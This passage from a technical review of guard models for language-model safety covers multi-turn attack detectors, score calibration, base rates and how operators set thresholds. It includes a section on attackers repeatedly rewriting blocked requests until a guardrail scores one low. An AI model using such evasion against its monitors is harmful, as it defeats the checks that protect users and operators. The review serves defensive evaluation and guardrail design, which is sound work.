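Mishra and colleagues designed the three signals in their weighted sum by hand. Topic drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the user's opening request and of the conversation now. The information signal tracks what the model has disclosed about each person or organisation, weighting more sensitive details more heavily. It squares the share of a profile that is complete, so two known details out of six count as 0.11 and five out of six as 0.69. The refusal signal measures how quickly refusals become rarer over the last six turns.

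Because that sum barely beats chance, the team detects risky conversations with CRA-Net DA, a trained recurrent network with about 52,000 parameters. At each turn, the network reads the three signals and five other numbers, such as the length of the reply. Its training discourages it from relying on the length of the conversation or the type of attack.

In the main result, this detector caught every harmful test conversation at a threshold that flagged no more than 1% of harmless ones. The team generated 2,000 eight-turn conversations from templates paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini, half of them harmful and half harmless versions on similar topics. But the 1% figure was measured on 1,000 real chats from ShareGPT, a public collection, so a detector could pass this test partly by distinguishing template text from real chat.

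The threshold is fragile. The team chose it using the same 1,000 chats on which it reported the false positive rate. The detector flagged none of these chats at a threshold of 0.492 and all of them at 0.476, so all their scores fell within a range of 0.016. The published recall also rises from 90% at the lower threshold to 100% at the higher one, which is impossible if both figures describe the same scores. The 90% may be the target that the team set on its validation data.

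Two harder tests gave weaker results. On an earlier benchmark with three attack types, the detector flagged 17.5% of the harmless synthetic conversations at a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful ones. When the team left one of five attack types out of training and tested on it, the AUC averaged 0.65. It was 0.26 for requests split into fragments, so harmless conversations usually scored higher than harmful ones in that test.

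The team also compared its scorers with two small guard models that read the full transcript and had not been trained on this benchmark. The human-written test contains 750 gradual attacks and 222 ShareGPT chats, each three user turns long.

| Scorer | AUC, synthetic conversations | AUC, human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of three signals | 0.523 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 (three attack types only) | 0.929 |
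| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.992 | 0.997 |

Qwen3Guard separates the classes almost perfectly on both tests. However, the published false positive rate for the human-written attacks is 100% at 90% recall, which is impossible with an AUC of 0.997, so at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

Mishra and colleagues prefer their detector where speed matters. They say Qwen3Guard takes about 1.2 seconds per conversation on an ordinary processor, but their timing table has no measurement for that model. The detector's inputs are also slow to compute. For an eight-turn conversation, its recurrent network takes only 0.2 milliseconds, but the three input signals take 73 milliseconds per turn, rising to 1.7 seconds per turn at 128 turns. The detector does give a new score after each turn, whereas the guard models would have to process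 the transcript again.

The weighted sum fails on real conversations because topic drift mostly measures changes of subject, which are common. On the synthetic test set, better weights raised the sum's AUC from 0.523 to 0.784, still well below either guard model's. The best weights found in the team's search put 95% on the refusal signal and none on drift.

A hand-built composite can also score well because of a flaw in the test data. On the public CoSafe dataset, the weighted sum had an AUC of 0.9999, but every gradual attack had three turns and every other conversation had one, so counting turns gave a perfect score. When the attacks were compared with harmless chats of equal length, the weighted sum's AUC was 0.083. Before relying on such a composite, an operator should compare it with a plain count of turns and with a small guard model that reads the whole conversation. If the guard model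 performs better, the signals may still help a reviewer see what changed and when.

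## Whether the score can be read as a probability

An operator can read a guard's scores as probabilities only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are unsafe. A guard can have a perfect AUC without being calibrated, as it would if it gave every unsafe item 0.52 and every safe item 0.51. Researchers usually test calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE).

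### Measuring calibration

Researchers first convert each risk score into the guard's confidence in its own verdict. With a cut-off of 0.5, a risk score of 0.97 is 97% confidence in "unsafe", and a score of 0.03 is 97% confidence in "safe". They then sort the items into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

ECE = (n_1/N)·|acc_1 − conf_1| + … + (n_M/N)·|acc_M − conf_M|

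Here N is the number of items and M is the number of bins. For each bin m, n_m is the number of items, acc_m is the share of correct verdicts and conf_m is the average confidence. The invented example below has 1,000 items and three bins.

| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 points |
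| 0.70–0.90 | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.90–1.00 | 700 | 97% | 87% | 10 points | 7.0 points |

The ECE is 9.5%. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so this guard is overconfident.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a scorer useful. If 30% of test items are unsafe, a scorer that gives every item 0.30 has an ECE of zero, because its confidence in "safe" is 70% and "safe" is correct 70% of the time. But since every item gets the same score, the scores can't be used to separate unsafe items from safe ones.

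The ECE also tends to come out too high on small samples. For example, if a bin holds five items that all have a confidence of 0.80, even a perfectly calibrated scorer will show an average gap of 13 points by chance alone.

### Four ways to correct a score

Developers can correct the scores without retraining the guard. In the table, z is the logit of the original risk score.

| Method | Corrected score | What it fits | Data needed |
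|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | sigmoid(z / T) | One number, T | Some labelled examples |
| Platt scaling | sigmoid(a·z + b) | Two numbers, a and b | Some labelled examples |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase that never goes down | The height and width of every step | Many labelled examples |
| Contextual calibration | sigmoid(z − z_blank) | Nothing | The guard's logit for an empty input |

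Temperature scaling makes scores less extreme if T is above 1 and more extreme if T is below 1. With T = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2, and the score drops from 0.98 to 0.88. Developers choose the T that makes the labels of a held-out set most likely. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T, so temperature scaling can't correct a guard that scores everything too high. Platt scaling, which Hossain and colleagues used in NEXUS, can correct this through its offset b.

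Isotonic regression sorts the labelled examples by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group has a smaller share of unsafe items. If 30% of items near 0.6 are unsafe but only 20% of an equal number near 0.7, both groups get a corrected score of 0.25. The method can fit any rising curve, but it needs enough examples in every part of the scale. It also gives merged items the same score, which loses some of the ranking.

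Contextual calibration needs no labels. The developer gives the model an input without content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one answer as a bias. If the blank input has a risk score of 0.10, an item that scored 0.40 gets a corrected score of 0.86. The method assumes that a blank input should score 0.5, which is doubtful for a guard model because an empty message is harmless.

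### When the correction matters

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope a, and contextual calibration keep the items in the same order, so they leave the ROC curve unchanged. An operator who has one scorer and sets its threshold from error rates measured on their own traffic doesn't need calibration, because they would make the same decisions with or without it.

Whether the score is a true probability matters when the threshold is set by weighing the harm of missed unsafe items against the harm of mistaken blocks. Suppose a missed unsafe item is nine times as bad as a mistaken block. Blocking is then worthwhile when the probability that an item is unsafe exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If the guard's logits are three times too large, a score of 0.10 corresponds to a true probability of 0.32, so applying the 0.10 threshold to the raw score would allow items with up to a 32%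 chance of being unsafe.

Calibration can also change decisions when an operator averages the logits of several scorers, because an overconfident scorer has too much influence on the average.

The last case is a threshold shared by several groups. A score of 0.80 might mean an 80% chance of harm in English but only 50% in Spanish. A shared threshold of 0.80 would then mistakenly block a larger share of the Spanish items that score at or just above it than of the English ones. Correcting the scores separately for each language keeps the order of items within each language but changes the order between languages, so it can change the overall ROC curve.

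### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) carried out the first broad study of calibration in guard models, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. They tested nine guards on twelve public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The team considers an ECE above 10% poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

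On prompts that attackers had rewritten to get past safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than that share. If both figures are right, more than 20 points of the ECE come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.80 would then probably miss many attacks that WildGuard flags at 0.50.

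The team also tried several corrections. They fitted each guard's temperature on one small dataset, XSTest, and used it on all the others. The table shows the average ECE for five of the guards. MD-Judge scores only responses.

| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
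| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive version | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Contextual calibration lowered the average calibration error for five of the six guards that score prompts, but raised it for seven of the nine that score responses. Temperature scaling lowered the average error on responses for eight of the nine guards, by at most 3.3 points, and had little effect on prompts.

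The averages may overstate how well contextual calibration works on prompts in practice. A correction that raises every risk score can do well on average if enough of the test sets contain only unsafe prompts. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction adds 5.3 to every logit and turns a risk score of 0.005 into 0.5. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, the correction reduced WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 0.2%. On OpenAI's moderation set, which also contains safe prompts, it increased the ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%. Llama Guard 2 shows the same pattern, although its average improved.

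Liu and colleagues also found that a response's score can depend on the prompt even when the response is blank. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a space. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16.4% after an unsafe one. A correction that uses only the final score cannot remove this effect, because a harmful response and a harmless response to a harmful prompt can get the same score.

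### Calibration in newer tests

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) compared six general-purpose language models with four guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them unsafe, from seven benchmarks. The general-purpose models were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from 2024. All six were overconfident. Their confidence averaged 94% and their accuracy averaged 74%, and their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12.6% to 36.8%.

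Fitting a single temperature for each model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, far more than in the earlier study. The main reason is probably that Hu fitted the temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, while Liu and colleagues applied a temperature from one dataset to different ones, though the models also differ. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and at 9.0 a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Llama-3.1-8B had the temperature of 9.0 and was right only 54% of the time, so the correction mostly pulled its scores towards 0.5.

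Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. The stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities for every model, but worse at identifying which verdicts were wrong. After temperature scaling, the token probabilities had a lower ECE than the stated confidence for five of the six models. A developer with access to the token probabilities and some labelled examples from the same kind of traffic should usually prefer the corrected token probabilities. One possible cause of the poor raw probabilities is training on human preferences, which may harm calibration according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

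The guard models were better calibrated on average, excluding one benchmark on moral judgments that their policies don't cover. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.6% for Aegis Guard, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer guards alongside the paper's own, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some words of a text and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It chooses the label that predicts the hidden words better, and uses the difference in log-likelihood as the logit. The table gives results over seven datasets. Its last column is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the guard gave to the correct label.

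| Guard | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on a dataset | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, 8 billion parameters | 8.8% | 1.9% and 16.0% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 9.5% | 2.5% and 26.6% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 10.9% | 2.1% and 23.8% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 12.7% | 3.4% and 27.1% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict mode | 13.8% | 3.2% and 26.9% | 0.48 |

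LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average, but it is only 0.8 points below Llama Guard 3 and by default needs six sets of predictions for every item. Results vary much more between datasets than between guards, and all five guards did best on the same dataset, the XSTest responses.

ECE figures for the same guard and dataset can differ between studies. On SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 25.3% in Liu and colleagues' test and 7.4% in Lek and colleagues' test. The latter used only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, which may explain part of the difference. Operators shouldn't compare ECE figures from different studies.

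In newer guards, too, the verdict on a response still depends on the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses first with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. With the unsafe prompts, the share flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 13 for Llama Guard 4 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses.

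A guard's scores can be well calibrated on familiar data. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 4.3% for a text and image guard that gives a label without written reasoning. Rescaling the scores with a single temperature lowered the error to 1.5%. For a guard that reasons first, 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1. A correction could change every 1 to 0.8, for example, but it can't separate items that have the same score.

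### Errors in the rare high scores

The ECE weights each bin by its number of items, and most items in real traffic get a low risk score. Errors in the high scores, the ones that lead to blocking, therefore barely affect the ECE. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 items score 0.01, and 1% of them are unsafe, which matches their score. The other 100 score 0.95 and are flagged, but only 30 of them are unsafe. The ECE is 0.65%, even though 70 of the 100 flagged items are safe.

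An operator can check the high scores by labelling a sample of items above the threshold. Some studies report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin between the average score and the share of items that are actually harmful, but a bin with few items can have a large gap by chance.

The negative log-likelihood gives more weight to confident mistakes. A wrong verdict adds 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. Llama Guard 4's ECE is only 3.2 points higher than Llama Guard 3's, but its negative log-likelihood is more than three times as high, which suggests that some of its wrong verdicts had near-100% confidence. A scorer that always returned 0.5 would get 0.69, much better than Llama Guard 4's 1.69. The six general-purpose models in Hu's test also did worse than 0.69 before correction.

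Hu computed the ECE separately for harmful and benign items to locate the errors. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of benign items, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones. OLMo-2-7B showed the opposite pattern. It had the lowest overall ECE of the five ranked models but missed 54% of harmful items. These figures show which mistakes a model tends to make, but they don't cleanly test calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model should give some harmful items a score of 0.3 and so wrongly label them "safe".

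### What a score means when unsafe items are rare

A calibrated score also depends on the base rate of the data used to calibrate it. Lek and colleagues, for example, convert their guard's logit into a probability on the assumption that safe and unsafe items are equally common. If the base rate changes from π_old to π_new, and the safe and unsafe items otherwise stay the same, the correction is:

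logit(p_new) = logit(p_old) + logit(π_new) − logit(π_old)

The table shows what scores calibrated on half-unsafe data mean at lower base rates.

| Score on half-unsafe data | 10% unsafe | 1% unsafe | 0.1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

If one item in a thousand is unsafe, a score of 0.90 means a probability of about 0.9% that an item is unsafe. For the true probability to be 90%, the score would have to be about 0.9999.

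Such low base rates are realistic. Chu and colleagues started from 21,012 different prompts that Taiwanese users had sent to a chatbot. Automatic filters selected 930 for human annotation, and the annotators judged 48 of them unsafe, or 0.2% of all the prompts. The filters may have missed other unsafe prompts. The team describes the final dataset as reflecting the natural distribution. It is 7.18% unsafe, but almost half of its unsafe prompts came from a language model and most of the rest from a discussion forum.

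The correction requires an estimate of the real base rate, which is hard to get when unsafe items are rare. If annotators find ten unsafe items in a random sample of 10,000, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through an easier case, in which the unsafe share of social media posts rises from 20% to 35%, so a score of 0.50 should become 0.68. It also cites a finding that 50 labelled examples can restore most of the lost calibration. But at a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 50 contains no unsafe items about 95% of the time.

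The safe items may also differ, because test sets often contain a larger share of harmless prompts that look dangerous than live traffic does. High scores are then rarer among safe items in live use, so an item scored 0.90 may have a more than 0.9% chance of being unsafe.

Converting a score into a rank among safe items doesn't avoid the base-rate problem. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which screens for phishing, computes roughly the share of legitimate messages that score at least as high as the current one. If that share is 1%, the message is unusual, but that doesn't make it 99% likely to be phishing. *ConformalGuard* warns against reading its value as a probability of phishing.

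### When the data changes

A change in the base rate is the easiest distribution shift to correct, because it moves every logit by the same amount. A shift is much harder to correct when the same kind of item becomes more or less likely to be unsafe. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the two in systems that answer only when they are confident enough. After a base-rate change, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting cannot help with the second kind of shift, because the requests themselves look the same as before. When that shift was large, even new labels were not enough, and the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether.

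A new language or region can damage the ranking as well as the calibration. Chu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 665 Taiwanese prompts, and it caught 56% of the unsafe ones and flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. About 69% of the prompts it missed were gossip-style questions, a convention of Taiwanese internet slang that can make a hostile remark look like curiosity. After the team fine-tuned the guard on 16,267 local prompts, the new version, TWGuard, caught 94% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 0.2% of the safe ones. The test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, so the improvement may be smaller on other Taiwanese text.

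The area under the precision-recall curve also rose, from 0.654 to 0.970. Llama Guard 3 had therefore ranked many unsafe prompts below safe ones, which temperature scaling or a new threshold could not have fixed. Although Qwen3Guard's training data included far more Mandarin, it made 21 false alarms in strict mode, 18 of them on political topics that the annotators considered ordinary discussion in Taiwan. Operators therefore can't assume that a score means the same thing in different regions just because the guard supports the language.

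A guard's calibration can also depend on which model wrote the responses it classifies. Liu and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreak prompts by the model that wrote them. WildGuard's expected calibration error was 9.2% for responses from Qwen and 37.3% for responses from Koala, an older chatbot. Part of this spread may be chance, because each of the ten groups contained only a fraction of the data. They suggest that guards trained on a single model's responses generalize poorly, but WildGuard was trained on responses from several models and its calibration still varied widely.

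The format of the input also affects calibration. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on logs of agents' actions and on policies absent from their training. Every public guard tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30% on at least one of these tests. The team then rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases as a prompt, a response, a conversation and logs from one or several agents. They used these versions to train the smallest Qwen3Guard to recognise the same case in every format. The training also penalised the guard when its confidence on one version was higher than the average probability it gave to the correct label on the others.

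On the unfamiliar formats, this lowered the ECE by 35 points on average and raised F1 by 45. Much of the improvement in calibration probably comes from more accurate verdicts, since a guard that makes fewer confident mistakes has a lower ECE even if its confidence stays the same. On ordinary prompts and responses, the ECE hardly changed.

Even a trivial change in format can greatly change a general-purpose model's error rates. Hu asked each model to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters on the benchmark of moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B's false positive rate rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. An operator who edits a judge's instructions should therefore recheck its calibration.

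*Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a detector can look well calibrated on curated safe prompts but have a very different false positive rate on real users' prompts.

### Users who search for low scores

The shifts described so far are unintentional, but an attacker can cause one deliberately by rewriting a blocked request until a version passes. This selects the unsafe requests that the scorer gets wrong, so a low score no longer indicates the same probability that a request is unsafe as it does on ordinary traffic.

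Suppose 1,000 ordinary prompts score 0.05, and 50 of them are unsafe, as calibration requires. Attackers then add 500 disguised requests with the same score. Now 550 of the 1,500 prompts are unsafe, so a prompt that scores 0.05 has a 37% chance of being unsafe. The base-rate correction can't fix this, because it raises the odds by the same factor at every score, while the attackers' requests are concentrated at the low scores.

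An attacker with a low success rate can still get past a guardrail that allows unlimited attempts. If each rewritten version of a prompt has a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold, and the attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. Kramár and colleagues state that the methods in their study of probes for Gemini do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Their probes' low error rates on a fixed set of prompts therefore don't show how the probes would perform against a persistent attacker.

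Scoring the response as well as the prompt may help, because a disguised request is useful to an attacker only if it produces a harmful answer. In Liu and colleagues' tests with jailbreaks, the expected calibration error (ECE) was generally higher for prompts than for responses. The operator can also consider the user's earlier prompts. A prompt that scores 0.05 is much more suspicious if the same user has just sent ten similar prompts that the guardrail blocked.

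## Setting the threshold and keeping it valid

If a guardrail's score is a calibrated probability, the operator can calculate the threshold from how bad it is to block safe content compared with allowing harmful content. Otherwise, the operator has to find it from error rates on labelled data. Either way, a threshold suits only one combination of scorer, policy and traffic, so the operator has to check it again when any of them changes.

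### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an item is unsafe, C_FN the cost of letting an unsafe item through, and C_FP the cost of blocking a safe one. Allowing the item has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a mistaken block, the threshold is 1/100, or 0.01. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't have to measure the harm of either mistake separately. If the score is uncalibrated, the operator can apply the same rule to labelled data that has the same base rate as live traffic, lowering the threshold in small steps as long as each newly flagged group contains at least one unsafe item for every 99 safe ones.

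Human review adds a third action and a second threshold. If a review costs R and always reaches the right verdict, it has a lower expected cost than allowing the item when p is above R / C_FN, and a lower expected cost than blocking it when p is below 1 − R / C_FP. If a mistaken block costs 1, a miss 99 and a review 0.2, the guardrail should allow items below about 0.002, block those above 0.80 and send the rest to a reviewer. Review saves the most at p = 0.01, where allowing and blocking each have an expected cost of 0.99, so a review that costs more than that is never worthwhile.

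Reviewers also make mistakes, which can greatly lower the upper threshold. If they miss 10% of unsafe items and block 5% of safe ones, review is the best option only when the probability that an item is unsafe is between about 0.003 and 0.07. An item with a probability of 0.30 should go to review if reviewers are perfect, but with these error rates the guardrail should block it. Review would have an expected cost of about 3.2, mostly from the harm reviewers would miss, compared with 0.7 for blocking.

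*SIRF* (2026) describes a production content-control system that rechecks traffic an older model has already flagged. It escalates the clearest violations, releases the clearest false alarms, and leaves undecided cases under the older model's controls. The cut-offs are very conservative and differ by class. The system escalates about 10% of flagged cases automatically and releases about 20% of the older model's false positives. *SIRF* gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

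### Few unsafe items, many false alarms

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are unsafe. A guardrail with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 unsafe exchanges and about 1,000 safe ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 8%. Raising the true positive rate to 100% would increase precision only to about 9%, while halving the false positive rate would increase it to about 15%.

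*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, in which π is the base rate:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

An evaluator can use this formula to convert results from a test set with many unsafe items into the precision to expect in use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, reports precision at a stated base rate this way.

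A precision of 8% may still be acceptable if a miss is much more harmful than a mistaken block. Without the guardrail, all 100 unsafe exchanges go through. With it, only ten do, but it also mistakenly blocks 1,000 safe exchanges. If a mistaken block counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 99, the guardrail lowers the total from 9,900 to 1,990. If each counts as one unit, it raises the total from 100 to 1,010.

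Operators often can't agree on such a ratio, so many start by limiting the false positive rate. They can measure this rate on safe traffic, which is plentiful, and it largely determines how many complaints and reviews to expect. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product for language models, chooses the thresholds with the highest F1 among those that flag at most 1% of safe items. According to *Gate AI*, operators report that people start to ignore or bypass the detector when the false positive rate exceeds roughly 1%. Chu and colleagues found in their deployments that false positives harmed the user experience and raised maintenance costs.

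A small error in the false positive rate can mean a lot of extra work. In an example from *ConformalGuard*, a security team receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. At a false positive rate of 1%, analysts have to read about 500 legitimate emails a day, and at 1.5%, about 750.

The operator can also limit the flag rate, which requires no labels. When unsafe exchanges are rare, the flag rate for all traffic is almost the same as the rate for safe traffic. In the example with a million exchanges, these rates are 0.109% and 0.100%. To flag one exchange in a thousand, the operator can set the threshold at the score that only the top 0.1% of recent traffic reaches. Anthropic's 0.1% limit on WildChat conversations works this way.

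F1 on a balanced test set is a poor guide for setting the threshold. *RUBRIC* (2026) shows that a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of items that are unsafe. That is 67% when half of the items are unsafe, but 0.02% when one in 10,000 is. *RUBRIC* also notes that if the validation set has few unsafe items, a single unsafe item can move the threshold with the best F1 to the end of the scale.

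Results from Chegini and colleagues show how misleading F1 can be. At its default threshold, their fine-tuned safety classifier with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe items on average and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. On a balanced set, those rates would give an F1 of about 80%. When the team limited the false positive rate to 5%, recall fell to 46.0%. At a 1% limit, recall fell to 13.8%, which would give an F1 of about 24% on a balanced set. F1 is therefore much higher at the default threshold, even though that threshold would produce about 153,000 false alarms in a million safe exchanges.

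### How many examples a limit requires

Confirming a low false positive rate takes many safe examples. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent safe items is (1 − r)^n. For r = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. Zero false alarms in 3,000 safe items therefore support, with 95% confidence, a rate below 0.1%. If there are false alarms, the operator can use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest rate that would produce that many or fewer at least 5% of the time.

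| False alarms found | Safe items needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 10 | about 17,000 |

A limit of 0.01% requires ten times as many items as a limit of 0.1%. The operator should plan for more than the minimum. Even if the guardrail's true rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, a sample of 3,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no false alarms. For an agent, each item has to be a whole run, because false alarms accumulate over the steps.

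A looser limit on misses requires fewer examples. If a guardrail catches 29 out of 29 unsafe examples, its miss rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. But if one exchange in 10,000 is unsafe, annotators would have to read about 290,000 random exchanges to find 29 unsafe ones. Operators therefore mostly measure misses on collected attacks, which may not resemble future ones.

These calculations apply to a single setting. Suppose an operator tries 20 versions of a judge's instructions, each with a true false positive rate of 0.1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 3,000 items. If the results were independent, at least one version would have a clean result 64% of the time, and an operator who picked that version would overestimate how good it is.

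### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Risk-controlling selection lets an operator try several thresholds without this problem. It can limit either kind of error. To limit misses, the operator proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, such as 10%, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 5%.
2. Collect labelled unsafe items that played no part in training or tuning, and list the thresholds to test.
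3. Start with the lowest threshold, which misses the fewest unsafe items, and calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its true miss rate.
4. If the bound is within the limit, go on to the next higher threshold.
5. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

The result is the most permissive threshold that passed, and so the one that blocks the fewest safe items. In this invented example with 300 unsafe items, it is 0.40:

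| Threshold | Unsafe items missed | Observed miss rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% | pass |
| 0.30 | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% | pass |
| 0.40 | 18 | 6.0% | 8.8% | pass |
| 0.50 | 24 | 8.0% | 11.1% | fail |

The observed miss rate at 0.50 is below 10%, but a sample of 300 is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%. The procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold whose true miss rate exceeds the limit. It can make that mistake only if the first threshold that exceeds the limit passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This bound holds for any number of thresholds, as long as the operator tests them in order.

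*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the same kind of scan to decide which of a language model's answers are reliable enough to release. Its standard version adds a fixed margin to the observed rate instead of calculating the Clopper–Pearson bound. With 300 items, the margin is 7.8 percentage points, so only the threshold of 0.20 would pass in the example. Both methods give a valid guarantee, but the fixed margin would make the guardrail block more safe items than necessary.

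*ConformalGuard* limits false alarms by a related method, conformal calibration. It compares each new email with a set of legitimate ones:

v = (1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With n = 2,000 and a limit of 1%, the system flags an email if at most 19 of the legitimate ones score at least as high. The system can also use several limits. In the proposed scheme, it passes emails with v above 0.10, sends those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and reversibly blocks the rest. At most 0.5% of legitimate emails should be blocked, and at most 10% should be either reviewed or blocked.

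This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a false positive rate above the limit. In tests of a BERT classifier with a limit of 1%, the rate averaged 0.6%. Its standard deviation across calibration sets was 0.6 percentage points with 100 legitimate emails per set and 0.2 with 1,000. *ConformalGuard* recommends calibrating on at least 1,000 legitimate emails and having people review everything at first.

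The table compares conformal thresholds with ones that the team chose on ordinary validation data. The limit was 1% in each case.

| Scorer | Different scores returned | False positive rate: validation | Conformal | Recall: validation | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, stated probability | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
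| GPT-4o, stated probability | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The two language models returned so few different scores that moving the threshold by one step changed the decision for many emails. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression didn't help with these ties. Running GPT-4o three times per email and averaging the results gave 105 different scores. Recall under the conformal threshold was then 73.2%, at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

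Claude's 4.0% false positive rate is hard to explain by chance alone, because a threshold that flagged at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails would rarely flag 4% of similar emails. Perhaps many emails shared the score at the 1% cut-off, so flagging that score flagged all of them. If so, a plain threshold one step higher might have worked just as well. *ConformalGuard* states that a raw threshold can produce the same decisions, and that the conformal method's advantage is finding that threshold before deployment.

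Both methods assume that future items come from the same source as the calibration items. *ConformalGuard* calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, where the false positive rate was 2.1%, twice the limit. The assumption is even less likely to hold for misses, because attackers look for requests that score low.

### Certifying a judge's instructions

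A judge model that returns only "block" or "allow" has no threshold to adjust, but the operator can change its instructions. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to the instructions instead of a threshold. The method looks for instructions that let through the most safe items while keeping the miss rate below a chosen limit, with at most a 10% chance of exceeding that limit.

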